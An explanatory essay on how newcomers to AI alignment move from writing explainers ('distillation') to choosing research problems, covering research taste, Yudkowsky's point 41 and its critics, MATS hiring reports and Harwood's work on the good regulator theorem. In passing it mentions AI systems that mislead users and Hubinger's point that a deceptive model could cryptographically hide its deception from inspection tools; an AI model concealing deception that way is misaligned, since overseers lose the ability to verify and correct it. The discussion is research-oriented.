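# From understanding existing AI alignment ideas to starting new research directions

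## What is distillation, and why do newcomers to alignment research start with it?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and stay under human control. Researchers disagree about how much work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who quit because current methods seemed good enough, and replies that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Some alignment researchers run experiments on AI models. Others do conceptual research, which consists of definitions, arguments and theorems about AI systems, and much of it is in forum posts that outsiders struggle to follow.

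Many newcomers to alignment research begin with what the field calls distillation, which means rewriting existing research so that others can understand it more easily. The finished piece is called an explainer. Machine-learning engineers use the word "distillation" for something else, training one model on another's outputs.

A newcomer who takes a general proof and explains it with a small numerical example has written a distillation. For example, according to a well-known argument in alignment, a system that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to let the user stop it. To illustrate this, suppose an AI system could take an action that is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. If the system acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If it asks first, and the user always judges correctly, the user blocks the bad action and the expected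 value rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The argument assumes that the user never errs. If the user judges wrongly with probability *e*, the expected value of asking falls to 9 − 10*e*, and once *e* passes 0.1 the system does better by not asking. A **research direction** is a question, with an approach to it, that could occupy one or more projects. One example is to study how much human error such a system can tolerate, using small models like this one. **Problem selection** means deciding which open question is worth working on and can be worked on now. This question is worth studying because real users make mistakes, and work can start now because only one assumption has to change. A **conjecture** is a new, specific claim that has not yet been proved or tested, such as the claim that asking is better than acting exactly when the user is less likely to err than the action is to turn out badly. When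 the good and bad outcomes are equally large, a line of algebra confirms this conjecture, but most conjectures are harder to confirm. A **research agenda** joins several directions with an argument for why they matter together. An agenda might combine this direction with work on users who disagree with each other and on systems that mislead their users, arguing that people need all three answers to keep AI systems correctable.

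The newcomer could have published the explainer without taking any of those further steps.

### From research debt to a call for distillers

The idea of distillation as a job in its own right goes back to *Research Debt*, a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter in the online journal Distill. They compared learning a research field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller, and argued that much of the climb is unnecessary. Getting an idea from one person to another takes work, which they called interpretive labor. Research debt builds up when an author could do this work once but leaves every reader to do it separately.

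Their argument was partly arithmetical. In a group of N researchers who all try to follow each other's work, each person writes one explanation and reads N − 1. Each new member therefore gives everyone more to read but no more to explain. Beyond some size, nobody can keep up, people retreat into narrower specialities, and the field fragments. Olah's blog posts had more than 100,000 readers on average, so saving each reader one second saved about 30 hours in total per post.

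Olah and Carter wrote that good explanations often transform an idea through better notation or abstractions, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. A field therefore cannot hand the job to beginners or other less skilled people. They also observed that plenty of people wanted to do this work but had no career path or role models, because colleagues did not regard it as a real research contribution. The journal was part of their attempt to change that. It went on hiatus in July 2021.

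The vocabulary spread anyway, though people used it more loosely. *Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020), a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, defined distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand. *Distillation and research debt* (Lizka, 2022) recommended the 2017 essay to a wider audience that March. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) still found that explanations were falling behind the volume of new research.

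In April 2022, John Wentworth's post *Call For Distillers* turned the idea into career advice for alignment. Wentworth (2022) complained that many technical researchers in the field write up their results poorly, and that writing them up well slows publication. Wentworth's own post on two equivalent ways of defining an abstraction appeared about two months after the rough mathematics was done, and Wentworth still thought the explanation was not very good.

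The post described two roles. An independent distiller works alone to explain published work, adding the motivation, new examples and the intuition behind the mathematics. Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, who makes videos about alignment. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. This saves the researchers time, and it can also speed up the research when the distiller finds a good example or a clearer way to see the idea. Wentworth's example was Mark Xu, who had written up the thinking of two established researchers and who, Wentworth believed, aimed to do technical research later. Wentworth thought this was a good strategy and expected it to be a common pathway, but he also expected people who specialised in distillation for the long term to become better at it.

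Wentworth's list of the skills distillation requires also indicates what it trains people to do. The skills include inventing examples while reading a mathematical argument, extracting the core story, writing and drawing clearly, and closing the communication gap between researcher and reader without demanding much effort from either. Inventing examples is close to research, since a new example can disprove a claim as well as illustrate it. The list doesn't include choosing an open question. Independent distillers choose what to distill, but only from results that someone else already thought worth pursuing.

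Distillation attracted beginners mostly for practical reasons. Anyone can pick a paper and explain it without a research job or a supervisor, and funders can easily inspect the result. Wentworth suggested showing a few good pieces in a grant application, but warned that the first attempts might not be very good. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum with the username grant made a stronger case, arguing that good distillers and good researchers have very similar skills, and that most people with those skills go into research for the status or the impact. On this view, that leaves room for newcomers, who build and demonstrate skill by writing explainers that are useful even if merely decent, as long as a senior researcher checks them for errors. If the skills are that similar, distillation is also training for research. That similarity is the part of the argument that most needs testing,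 because someone can understand a result as well as a researcher does but lack the judgement that led to it.

### Contests, a practicum and a disappointing harvest

Organisers responded within weeks. UC Berkeley Effective Altruism, a student group, launched an AI Safety Distillation Contest for undergraduates. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 221* advertised the contest with a first prize of $2,500. SERI MATS (now MATS), a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, included distillation in its programme.

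The most structured effort was a six-week study group. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) invited people who had finished an introductory AI safety course, or had equivalent knowledge, to join groups of three or four with a facilitator, starting in September. Participants would spend the first two weeks forming a hypothesis about what makes a distillation helpful and which techniques produce one. They would then learn to break down difficult source material, write for two weeks, and use the sixth week to review whether the hypothesis had held up. The first week, which covered how to judge a distillation's impact, came closest to addressing problem selection, but participants would only be choosing between possible explanations. One applicant asked for some writing in the first week, and described distillation as a Plan B in case research engineering did not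 work out.

Before the practicum began, *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022) argued that encouragement and prize money by themselves would produce many mediocre explanations, because they wrongly assume that people already know how to explain things well and only lack a reason to do it. According to the post, explaining depends heavily on taste, almost nobody can do it reliably, and it is hard to learn alone. Mentorship would help but would not scale, so the post mainly recommended studying exposition as a science to work out which techniques succeed.

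Wentworth broadly agreed in the comments, saying that the call had taken little effort to write and had not addressed the main bottleneck. Wentworth also warned of the illusion of transparency, in which an explanation feels clear without having conveyed the idea, and suggested guarding against it by using the supposed understanding for something. Another participant in the discussion thought that most distillations on the forum, including many of their own, had been useful as a learning exercise but "completely useless for most other people".

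A later commenter on *Call For Distillers* judged the whole wave of distillations much the same way. Some were great, the commenter wrote, but so many were disappointing that the word "distillation" in a title had become off-putting. The commenter's explanation was that good distillation takes a great deal of skill, but people naturally write distillations while they are still trying to learn, so most of the writers "aren't skilled yet". The commenter also pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, people who would invest in the craft, whereas contests and fellowship exercises produce distillations.

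Both verdicts are experienced readers' impressions and are not based on a count. They also concern how useful explainers are to readers. An explainer that helps nobody else may still have taught its writer a great deal, as the participant who called the pieces a learning exercise clearly believed. It is harder to say what the writer learned. Understanding a theorem is progress, but it may not bring someone closer to knowing what to prove next.

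### Is distillation separate from research?

Several commenters on Wentworth's post denied that distillation is a distinct activity. One argued that it differs only superficially from original research, because original researchers also read something, feel confused and gradually become less so, though they may not write up how it happened. Someone who studies a text to teach it may also discover a mistake in it, and that discovery is original research. This commenter had started in the field by spending a few months writing unoriginal explanations, and remembered it as a great way to learn.

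A second commenter said the distinction comes from thinking of alignment as mathematics, where progress means proving theorems that nobody can dispute, even if they are badly written up. Conceptual alignment work looks more like a long argument, with rejoinders, clarifications and retractions, so carefully restating a position already contributes to it.

A mathematician in the thread gave a reason to expect that explaining work will expose errors. The mathematician works in two research areas, one that requires full explanations and one that accepts incomplete ones. The second sometimes moves faster but has gaps in its foundations, and critical points are sometimes in details that nobody wrote down. The mathematician added that this was mainly a complaint about rigour, which often accompanies good explanation but is not the same thing.

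Others wanted to keep distillation distinct from research. One thought that a fairly large group of would-be alignment researchers would never be very effective at research and might do more good as distillers, which makes sense only if the two kinds of work require different abilities. Another had assumed that distillers start once others are confident that the claims are correct, and asked whether spotting mistakes was part of a distiller's job.

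Part of this dispute is about what "distillation" means. *The benefits of distillation in research* defines it as reorganising existing information and ideas into a new perspective. The practicum's draft curriculum went further by suggesting exercises such as mapping possible routes to advanced AI and the arguments for taking one over another. A reader of the curriculum reasonably objected that a definition this wide includes any clearly presented conceptual research. Since the wide definition already includes some original research, it is only worth asking whether distillation leads to original research if the word has its narrow meaning of rewriting existing research so that others can understand it. The answer then depends on what happens to the people who do it.

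The narrow definition also limits what the argument from mistakes can show. A writer who finds an error in a published proof has contributed something new, and the first commenter was right to call that research. But the argument establishes only that such discoveries can happen, not how often they do or what the writer does next. Telling a trivial error from an important one that present tools can't repair is problem selection, and proposing a corrected claim is conjecture.

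### How newcomers meet mentors

A newcomer seldom has to make those judgements alone. Newcomers usually meet a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises them, often for a few months, through a fellowship. Cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that accept applicants from outside universities and laboratories and offer funding or free places; most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Grants are a second route, since they fund independent work that a researcher may notice. Forum posts are a third, and distillation is directly useful for writing them. Wentworth advised would-be adjuncts to explain some of a researcher's public work, or to interview the researcher and write up the conversation, and then just ask about working together.

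Fellowships also affect which skills a newcomer gets to practise. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that four programmes listed publicly, and treated each project as a bet by the field on how to train its next researchers. A mentor who advertises a specific project has already done much of the work of choosing the problem. A newcomer can therefore explain published papers well, then work well on a mentor's question, and still have little practice at finding their own. By contrast, *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026), which collects advice from conversations around a September conference, encourages newcomers to do things, ideally with other people, and to hold their own views so that they have something to revise.

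Whether distillation prepares people for that kind of independence depends on whether it improves two skills, and it may improve only one. The first is problem selection, which means telling which open questions are worth the effort and ready to be worked on. The second is conjecture, which means proposing a specific claim that isn't in any of the papers they explained.

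## What does starting a research direction require beyond understanding?

Someone explaining the published argument that an unsure AI system should ask before acting already knows the conclusion. They only have to find an example, work out the numbers and check that asking gives the better result. If the example gives the wrong answer, redoing the calculation will usually reveal the mistake within minutes. If the calculation is right but the wording is misleading, a reader or the original author can point that out within days.

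Someone who wants to start a research direction from the same argument has no such target. They have to notice that the assumption of an unerring user, which most readers treat as a harmless simplification, leaves a question open. They have to judge whether the answer would change anything, which it won't if users rarely misjudge important decisions. They also have to decide how far to take the question. A fixed error rate needs only a line of algebra, but a model in which the system can influence the user's mistakes may be too complicated to produce any results. Then they propose an answer and work on it for months. Even if the answer is correct, whether the question was a good choice depends on whether other people find a use for it.

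A researcher choosing new questions gets much less feedback than a writer explaining existing ideas. Suppose the writer publishes one explainer a month and receives five useful corrections on each, or 60 a year. If the researcher needs four months to find out whether a question was worth choosing, they can learn this about only three questions a year. Chris Olah writes in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their choices each year.

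Three verdicts are also too few to separate judgement from luck. A researcher whose choices turn out well 30% of the time will have at least two successes out of three in about 22% of years. One whose choices turn out well half the time will do so in 50% of years, so neither can learn much from one good year. The writer's 60 corrections don't make up for this, because nearly all of them concern whether the writer understood the answer and explained it clearly, not whether the question was worth asking.

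### Why research taste is slow to learn

Researchers call the judgement behind such choices "research taste". Olah uses the phrase narrowly, to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, defines it more broadly, as the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher whenever a decision has no obvious right answer. Choosing problems is the most visible part of taste in this broader sense, which also includes telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that separates two explanations, and finding the central claim in disorganized findings.

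Nanda puts that last skill under communication and distillation, so by his account a distiller already practises one part of research taste. He also thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, and improving one part of it often helps with the rest. This is encouraging for people who start by writing explainers, but he doesn't say how much one part helps another.

Nanda breaks taste down into gut intuition, a conceptual framework for the subject, a strategic picture of what the field needs, and enough conviction to persist through setbacks. People can learn much of the framework and the strategic picture by reading papers and talking to experienced researchers, so careful distillation should help with both. Intuition is harder to learn, and Nanda compares it to a neural network that starts out badly and improves only by seeing many examples of decisions and their outcomes. Researchers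 may see how an experiment turns out within hours or days, but may wait months or years to see how a choice of project turns out, so they collect far fewer examples of project choices. Nanda therefore tells newcomers to expect their strategic judgement to lag behind their other skills, and to rely on mentors or established directions in the meantime.

People also tend to develop conviction well before their intuitions are reliable enough to justify it. Nanda often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that watching a few of those ideas fail helps them a lot. Distillers seldom have that experience, because they write about other people's ideas, which have usually survived some scrutiny already.

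Nanda writes from experience mentoring in an experimental field, where a bad idea often fails visibly. Conceptual research has fewer experiments that could expose a bad idea, so feedback there may well be even slower.

A researcher who writes as L Rudolf L reached a similar view by interviewing people who had done good research, including Nanda. L Rudolf L wanted to find out what a bright technical person who was learning fast would get wrong without noticing, or couldn't fix quickly. The resulting model has three parts: taste, paranoia about one's own results, and communication. Many people apparently learn the paranoia from a single round of peer review, though they may need to be more paranoid than they expect. Taste takes longest to develop, and L Rudolf L thinks it probably accounts for most of the difference between junior and senior researchers.

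Research involves searching through a very large number of possibilities, so small advantages multiply. If a proof takes four steps, someone who picks the right move 80% of the time completes it on about 41% of attempts (0.8⁴), while someone who picks the right move 60% of the time completes it on about 13%. Knowledge that rules out hypotheses in advance has a similar effect, since five extra bits of evidence leave one thirty-second as many possibilities to search. L Rudolf L saw the difference while stuck on the mathematics of a master's thesis. An hour with a supervisor, a doctoral student, achieved more than several hours alone, and a professor then found something that worked within fifteen minutes.

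Reading widely is a limited way to catch up because journals and conferences mostly publish ideas that worked. Suppose twenty groups each try an idea, and four succeed and publish. A newcomer who studies all four papers can see what the successful ideas have in common, but not whether the sixteen failures had it too. Distillers filter the sample again by picking the published papers they most admire. L Rudolf L adds that selection is imperfect, so readers do see some bad papers, and that anyone who has just read a result can easily believe they would have guessed it.

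Mentors can provide some of the feedback that researchers would otherwise get from failed experiments. A large machine-learning experiment might take a month to set up and run, while an experienced researcher can comment on ten ideas in an hour. L Rudolf L estimates that this is about 7,000 times faster. That figure counts every hour of the month, including nights, and a mentor's opinion is less reliable than an experiment. The advantage is still large enough to explain why Olah's list of exercises for improving research taste starts with asking a mentor to rate ideas.

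Proposing ideas seems to be easier than choosing between them. L Rudolf L once expected a shortage of ideas to be a major bottleneck, but found that many came easily, because a field that looks finished from a distance turns out to be full of simple, unanswered questions. L Rudolf L had been a full-time researcher for only about six months when writing this, so the account is good evidence of how the early stages feel but weaker evidence of whether the ideas were good. If the experience is typical, familiarity with a subject may be enough to start producing conjectures, and newcomers should expect to struggle with choosing problems.

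### Yudkowsky's test

Nanda and L Rudolf L both think people can learn what they lack, given enough feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has said he doesn't know how to teach it to anyone. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists more than forty points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and several of the last ones concern the people working on the problem.

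In point 41 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argued that reading the document and agreeing with it can't make anyone a core alignment researcher. He said that takes the ability "to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He was sure that some of his analysis was mistaken, and claimed that the new basic work of noticing and fixing those flaws takes the same ability as writing the list. Elsewhere in the document, he reported working these things out with "the null string" as input, meaning that nobody had argued him into them. He had little hope for people who wait for a persuasive argument. He also doubted that celebrated researchers from fields with quick feedback would do equally well without it.

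On this view an excellent explainer shows very little about its writer's potential, because the original paper was a prompt.

Yudkowsky described a gentler version of the test fifteen years earlier, in *Truly Part Of You* (2007). Someone who believes that light is waves only because a physicist said so would have to ask a physicist again if they lost the belief. Yudkowsky suggested asking of any piece of knowledge, "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" The test gets harder as one imagines deleting more. He thought he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he forgot every proof of it. If he forgot the theorem as well, he thought he could still calculate the third side of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, provided someone told him it was calculable. He was less sure that he would notice, without that hint, that there was a theorem to prove.

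Anyone given the hint in that last case, that the length is calculable, already knows which question to ask and that it has an answer, so only the calculation is left. The same exercise works for the argument about asking before acting. Forgetting the numbers tests whether a writer can rebuild the calculation, which a good distiller should manage easily. Forgetting the conclusion tests whether they would have conjectured that asking helps. Forgetting the whole topic tests whether they would ever have wondered how a system's uncertainty affects its willingness to be stopped, and writing an explainer gives no practice at that.

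The 2007 essay is more hopeful than *AGI Ruin* about what regeneration can teach. It presents the question as a habit anyone can adopt, and gives a practical reason to do so. A shepherd counts sheep by dropping a pebble into a bucket as each one leaves and removing a pebble as each one returns. An apprentice who has only memorised the routine won't know what to do about an extra pebble, and won't think to automate the count if they find a plant that drops a seed whenever a bird passes. Someone who could have invented the system can repair and improve it. If that is right, deep enough understanding does lead towards new work, and distillers could deliberately aim for it.

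The test is hard to score because nobody can actually delete a memory. One reader of the essay described deriving the quadratic formula from scratch to help a daughter, but could not tell how much faint memories had guided the work.

### What would show that Yudkowsky is wrong?

Yudkowsky's claim in point 41 is about how skills go together, so evidence could refute it. If people regularly found and repaired serious mistakes in work they could never have started, that would show that noticing flaws and writing unprompted are separate abilities. If people who once needed the list to see the problems later identified important ones by themselves, that would suggest reading and practice could lead to the ability. A direct test would be to have newcomers write down the main difficulties of alignment before reading about them, then give them an argument with real flaws to find. On Yudkowsky's view,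 the two scores should be correlated, and training should not improve one without the other.

Yudkowsky offered no such test. His main evidence was that nobody else had written such a list in the years he had spent on other things, though he allowed that someone might have had the knowledge and been unable to write it up. In the comments, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger called this unfair, because any overview reflects its author's choice of what to include and nobody else would have published the same selection. Hubinger was confident that he, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in Yudkowsky's list, and he matched its points to earlier publications one by one. He then picked three of the matches at random for a closer comparison. One commenter accepted the first, had reservations about the second and thought the third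 plainly missed Yudkowsky's point.

Another commenter suggested that the real complaint was that nobody else was discovering new items for the list, and remembered one of Hubinger's best-known papers as "prompted" rather than written from scratch. They also doubted that Yudkowsky had started from nothing. Yudkowsky replied that the string he started from had been "nearly empty", and named several earlier writers, including Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge, from whose work he had learned that the topic was important to look at. This is a significant concession because it means that other people helped him choose the problem.

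Yudkowsky also challenged Hubinger to name some difficulties that the list had left out, and Hubinger produced five off the top of his head. One was that nobody can verify a model's safety without access to its training process, even with perfect inspection tools, because a deceptive model could have hidden its deception cryptographically. Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn the answer into a post and keep going, but maintained that his own list had aimed at more central difficulties. Yudkowsky had only asked for difficulties, and Hubinger had to supply them himself. This suggests that "prompted" and "unprompted" are too crude as categories, since a mentor who asks what is missing from an argument does much less of the work than one who assigns a project.

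Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, rejected point 41 of *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought *AGI Ruin* was mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritise, and that its choice of important ideas mainly reflected Yudkowsky's own interests. His centre's report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. He estimated that about half of them overlapped, and he thought the rest were, if anything, more important.

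These replies weaken the evidence for the claim but leave open whether finding flaws and writing unprompted are one ability. Christiano wrote, about a different part of the document, that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field, which is a reason to think they are separate abilities. Wentworth disputed this as a general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, so checking is harder in this case. Christiano answered that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and Wentworth replied that this is true only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem.

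They disagree less once someone else has found the mistake. Christiano pointed out that people can usually confirm a security hole in software after someone shows it to them, even when nobody can easily tell whether the software has one. Finding a hole unaided is harder, but the code still limits where to look.

A published argument limits the reader's search in the same way, which is the best objection to Yudkowsky's claim. The author has already chosen the subject, stated the assumptions and put the steps in order. A reader who doubts a step only has to examine it, while the author had to pick it out of everything that might have been worth considering. Readers can therefore find real errors in work they didn't originate, as two researchers did in 2025 with a published proof by Wentworth and David Lorell.

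The objection is weaker for omissions. Noticing that a list of dangers leaves out the most important one takes nearly the same search as writing the list, because nothing in the text indicates what is missing. Yudkowsky is probably right about omissions and wrong about false steps. Distillation gives people plenty of practice at checking written steps, but much less at noticing omissions.

### Do employers want people who start new directions?

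The fellowship programme MATS has twice asked people in the field which kinds of researcher they need. For the first report, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, drew on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, funders, organisation leaders and others. They sorted people into three rough types:

- **Connectors** are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and create new research directions.
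- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and learn from each one what to try next.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as communicators and managers.

A distiller who enjoys helping a research team explain its work already resembles an amplifier, but becoming a connector takes much longer. Interviewees repeatedly told MATS that study and experimental experience alone don't fully develop the skills. Connectors tend to know the literature widely and regularly debate ideas with a circle of people, and those debates turn first intuitions into usable agendas and experiments. This makes connectors difficult to train, because the experienced people they need to argue with have little time, and they may produce few results while learning. They are also hard to recognise in advance. Most interviewees trusted extended conversations with several experts, usually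 over weeks, more than test scores.

Few organisations wanted to hire connectors, although most would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. At most small organisations, the founder was already a connector and needed people to help pursue their ideas. Funders preferred proposals within a few promising directions to many speculative new ones. Universities rated connectors more highly than companies did, but still wanted iterators most. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become connectors, and one interviewee complained that plenty of "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas. The low demand for inexperienced connectors would make sense if taste takes years to develop and employers can't easily tell who has it.

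MATS returned to the subject with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Technical teams still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day work of running experiments. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the most elusive. Some employers complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short for them to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. At the hypothetical rate above, a project of that length would produce less than one verdict on problem selection.

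Teichman called the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Its prediction about connectors came from people who were mostly still hiring iterators. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound. Teichman added that the emphasis was shifting, with some labs now wanting a mix of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with exceptional taste.

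Many good careers in alignment don't require starting a research direction. An iterator can spend years answering important questions that someone else chose. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring needs, found that research managers, senior operations staff and people who build up the field were all hard to recruit, and that only a few dozen grantmakers worked on AI safety worldwide. According to the review, a great research manager need not be a great researcher, and could have more impact by helping several researchers than by working alone. Someone who understands the field and explains it well already has part of what these jobs require, and may have no reason to start an agenda.

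## How can an explanation turn into a research project?

Research projects sometimes begin where a writer got stuck explaining other people's work. The writer may not fully understand the work, the published text may leave something out, or the field may not know the answer. It is hard to tell which while the writer is still struggling with the paragraph.

The good regulator theorem, a result about control, has gaps of every kind. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what they described as a proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their paper has more than 1,700 citations, and the theorem interests alignment researchers because it seems to bear on whether a capable AI system needs an internal model of the world. Alfred Harwood, then on a fellowship for theoretical work on agents, set out to learn the theorem and found the paper misleading and hard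 to read. In late 2024 he published *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, partly to test his own understanding and partly because he couldn't find an explanation of a sensible length.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in a random state S, a regulator sees S and takes an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. They called a regulator good if it minimises the Shannon entropy of Z (a measure of how spread out the outcomes are) and never randomises unnecessarily. They proved that a good regulator always takes the same action in the same state. A device can meet that condition without containing anything most people would call a model.

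A reader who doesn't know Shannon entropy will get lost in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper on the good regulator theorem, but a textbook can fix that. The mathematician John Baez knows plenty about entropy and still got stuck, because the paper itself was unclear. A comment on Wentworth's *Fixing the good regulator theorem* (2021) quotes his complaint that the 1970 paper uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and doesn't clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion. He had to guess at the core of the theorem and derive his own version. Even a clear rewrite would leave open what a good regulator does when it sees only part of the system, because Conant and Ashby assumed that it sees everything.

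Only a gap in what the field knows is a research problem. In the other two cases, somebody already has the answer, and the writer's job is to find it and pass it on. But a step missing from a text can turn out to be a research problem. If an author can supply the step on request, the text was incomplete, but if nobody can, the field doesn't know the result after all. An error in a published proof, like the one in Wentworth and Lorell's, may likewise turn out to be a gap in the text or in what the field knows.

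### Telling the gaps apart

Building an example is usually the easiest way to check. Harwood's explainer has one with three equally likely system states. In two of them, the regulator always produces outcome 1. In the other, it tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 3. Outcome 1 then has probability 5/6 and outcome 3 has 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produces outcome 1 instead, the entropy falls to zero. If numbers like these clear up the confusion, the gap was in the writer's understanding. If they contradict the text, the text has an error or leaves out an assumption.

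Asking the author can show whether the text left something out or the problem is unsolved, though someone else may know the answer even if the author doesn't. If the author isn't available, other readers may be able to answer. One reader of Harwood's explainer could hardly believe that the famous theorem proved so little and asked whether anyone could confirm it. Another commenter pointed out that Wentworth had independently stated the theorem the same way, and Harwood quoted the original wording.

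That leaves the literature, which newcomers know least well. Harwood illustrated the theorem with a thermostat that measures the outside temperature. A reader objected that a real thermostat measures the room temperature, which is the outcome and not the disturbance, so the theorem doesn't cover it or any other controller that senses what it controls. A newcomer might have taken this for an open problem and tried to prove a version with feedback. Harwood later referred the reader to the internal model principle, a similar result that can cover systems in continuous time.

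New papers on the theorem also keep appearing. *General agents contain world models* (June 2025) includes much the same conclusion as Harwood's, that the 1970 theorem establishes only that the regulator's behaviour is deterministic. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (August 2025) extended the theorem. In its version, an agent regulates its environment well exactly when an observer can interpret the agent as holding and updating beliefs about that environment, although the observer doesn't have to interpret it that way. Anyone planning either contribution that summer would have been too late, and could not have found this out by asking Conant and Ashby.

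### Ways to expose a gap

Stating every assumption is one way that explaining an idea carefully can reveal gaps in it. Harwood wrote down the assumptions that the regulator sees the system perfectly and that S and R fully determine the outcome. He also noted that the argument needs no assumption about how likely each system state is, so readers know that it can't be generalised further in that respect.

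Writers can then drop an assumption and see which results no longer hold. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (Xu, 2022) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's outline of how major problems get solved. In his outline, researchers find a method that works on a few simplified cases, realise that those cases all share some property P, and look for cases without it. An explainer's worked example is often such a simplified case, chosen because it is well-behaved, so it is useful to name the property that makes it well-behaved.

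Small examples are useful for finding questions as well as for checking answers. Suppose a regulator receives one of two equally likely signals, and after either signal it can force outcome *a* or outcome *b* with certainty. If it forces *a* after one signal and *b* after the other, the signal determines the outcome, but the overall entropy of the outcome is one bit. Forcing *a* after both signals brings the entropy to zero. For a regulator that minimises entropy, the best response to one signal therefore depends on the response to the other. A regulator that maximises expected utility can choose the best action for each signal separately. The example takes a minute to construct and shows why a proof about utility might fail for entropy.

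Restating one theory in another's language takes more knowledge, because the writer has to understand both. Jonas Hallgren argued for it most directly in *The benefits of distillation in research*. Besides summarising and clarifying, Hallgren described re-examination, in which a writer uses the ideas of one agenda to look at another problem. In an invented example, the writer takes a theory that approximates very wide neural networks by linear ones and applies it to getting AI systems to reveal what they know. The writer might then ask what conditions would let someone verify the linearised network, or which terms can't be left out of the approximation.

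According to Hallgren, such work usually ends in a set of open questions. Hallgren gave no count of cases, and the claim is partly true by construction, since anyone who applies a theory somewhere new will finish with questions they can't answer. Hallgren also admitted that this kind of work doesn't continue or formalise the ideas, or answer the questions it raises. Somebody still has to pick a question, turn it into a precise claim and spend months on it.

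### From the regulator theorem to a paper on world models

Harwood did carry some questions forward. Wentworth had studied a regulator that sees only a signal X, which may be imperfect evidence about the system state S. He proved that if this regulator maximises expected utility without needless randomness, its action depends only on how likely X makes each state. He said he wasn't sure the result held when the goal is to minimise entropy, and then moved on to a more complicated theorem.

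In early 2025 Harwood settled the matter in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof holds the regulator's behaviour fixed for every signal except one, for which the regulator takes one action with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture, *q*P₁ + (1 − *q*)P₂. Entropy is concave, so a mixture is at least as spread out as its parts are on average, and entropy is lowest at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1 unless P₁ and P₂ are the same. Randomising therefore never gives lower entropy than always taking the better action. A similar argument shows that a good regulator treats two signals alike if they give the same probabilities for the system's states. It therefore behaves as if it first worked out those probabilities and then acted on them, whatever its internal workings.

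The new result drops both assumptions listed in the explainer. Its proof follows the structure of the 1970 proof, which Harwood had rebuilt to explain it. At first he thought the outcome had to follow deterministically from the state and the action, but he later found that the proof worked without this. All of this is good evidence that explaining the theorem gave him the tools to extend it.

The question came from Wentworth's post, where the entropy problem had seemed like it might lead to deeper puzzles about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Harwood told a commenter that he had wanted to resolve what the post left open. The proof did that, and the problem didn't lead to those deeper puzzles. The commenter who had raised the thermostat objection thought the theorem was useless. Harwood agreed that it was useless for most practical control but valued it for understanding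 optimisation.

Harwood then worked on a larger project with Jose Faustino and Alex Altair, who had led Harwood's fellowship. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, which first appeared in February 2026, they examined how much an agent's successful behaviour reveals about its world. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, paid for the work.

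Their environment has *n* states, with *m* possible actions in each. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, so there are *mⁿ* policies. Someone who initially knows nothing about the environment treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Each policy is then best in an equal share of the possible environments, because relabeling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely one where another is best. Ties between policies have probability zero. Learning which policy is best therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of *mⁿ*, which is *n* log₂ *m* bits of information. With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so learning the best one gives three bits. Fully describing that environment takes 12 independent probabilities, so the policy contains only a very partial model of it.

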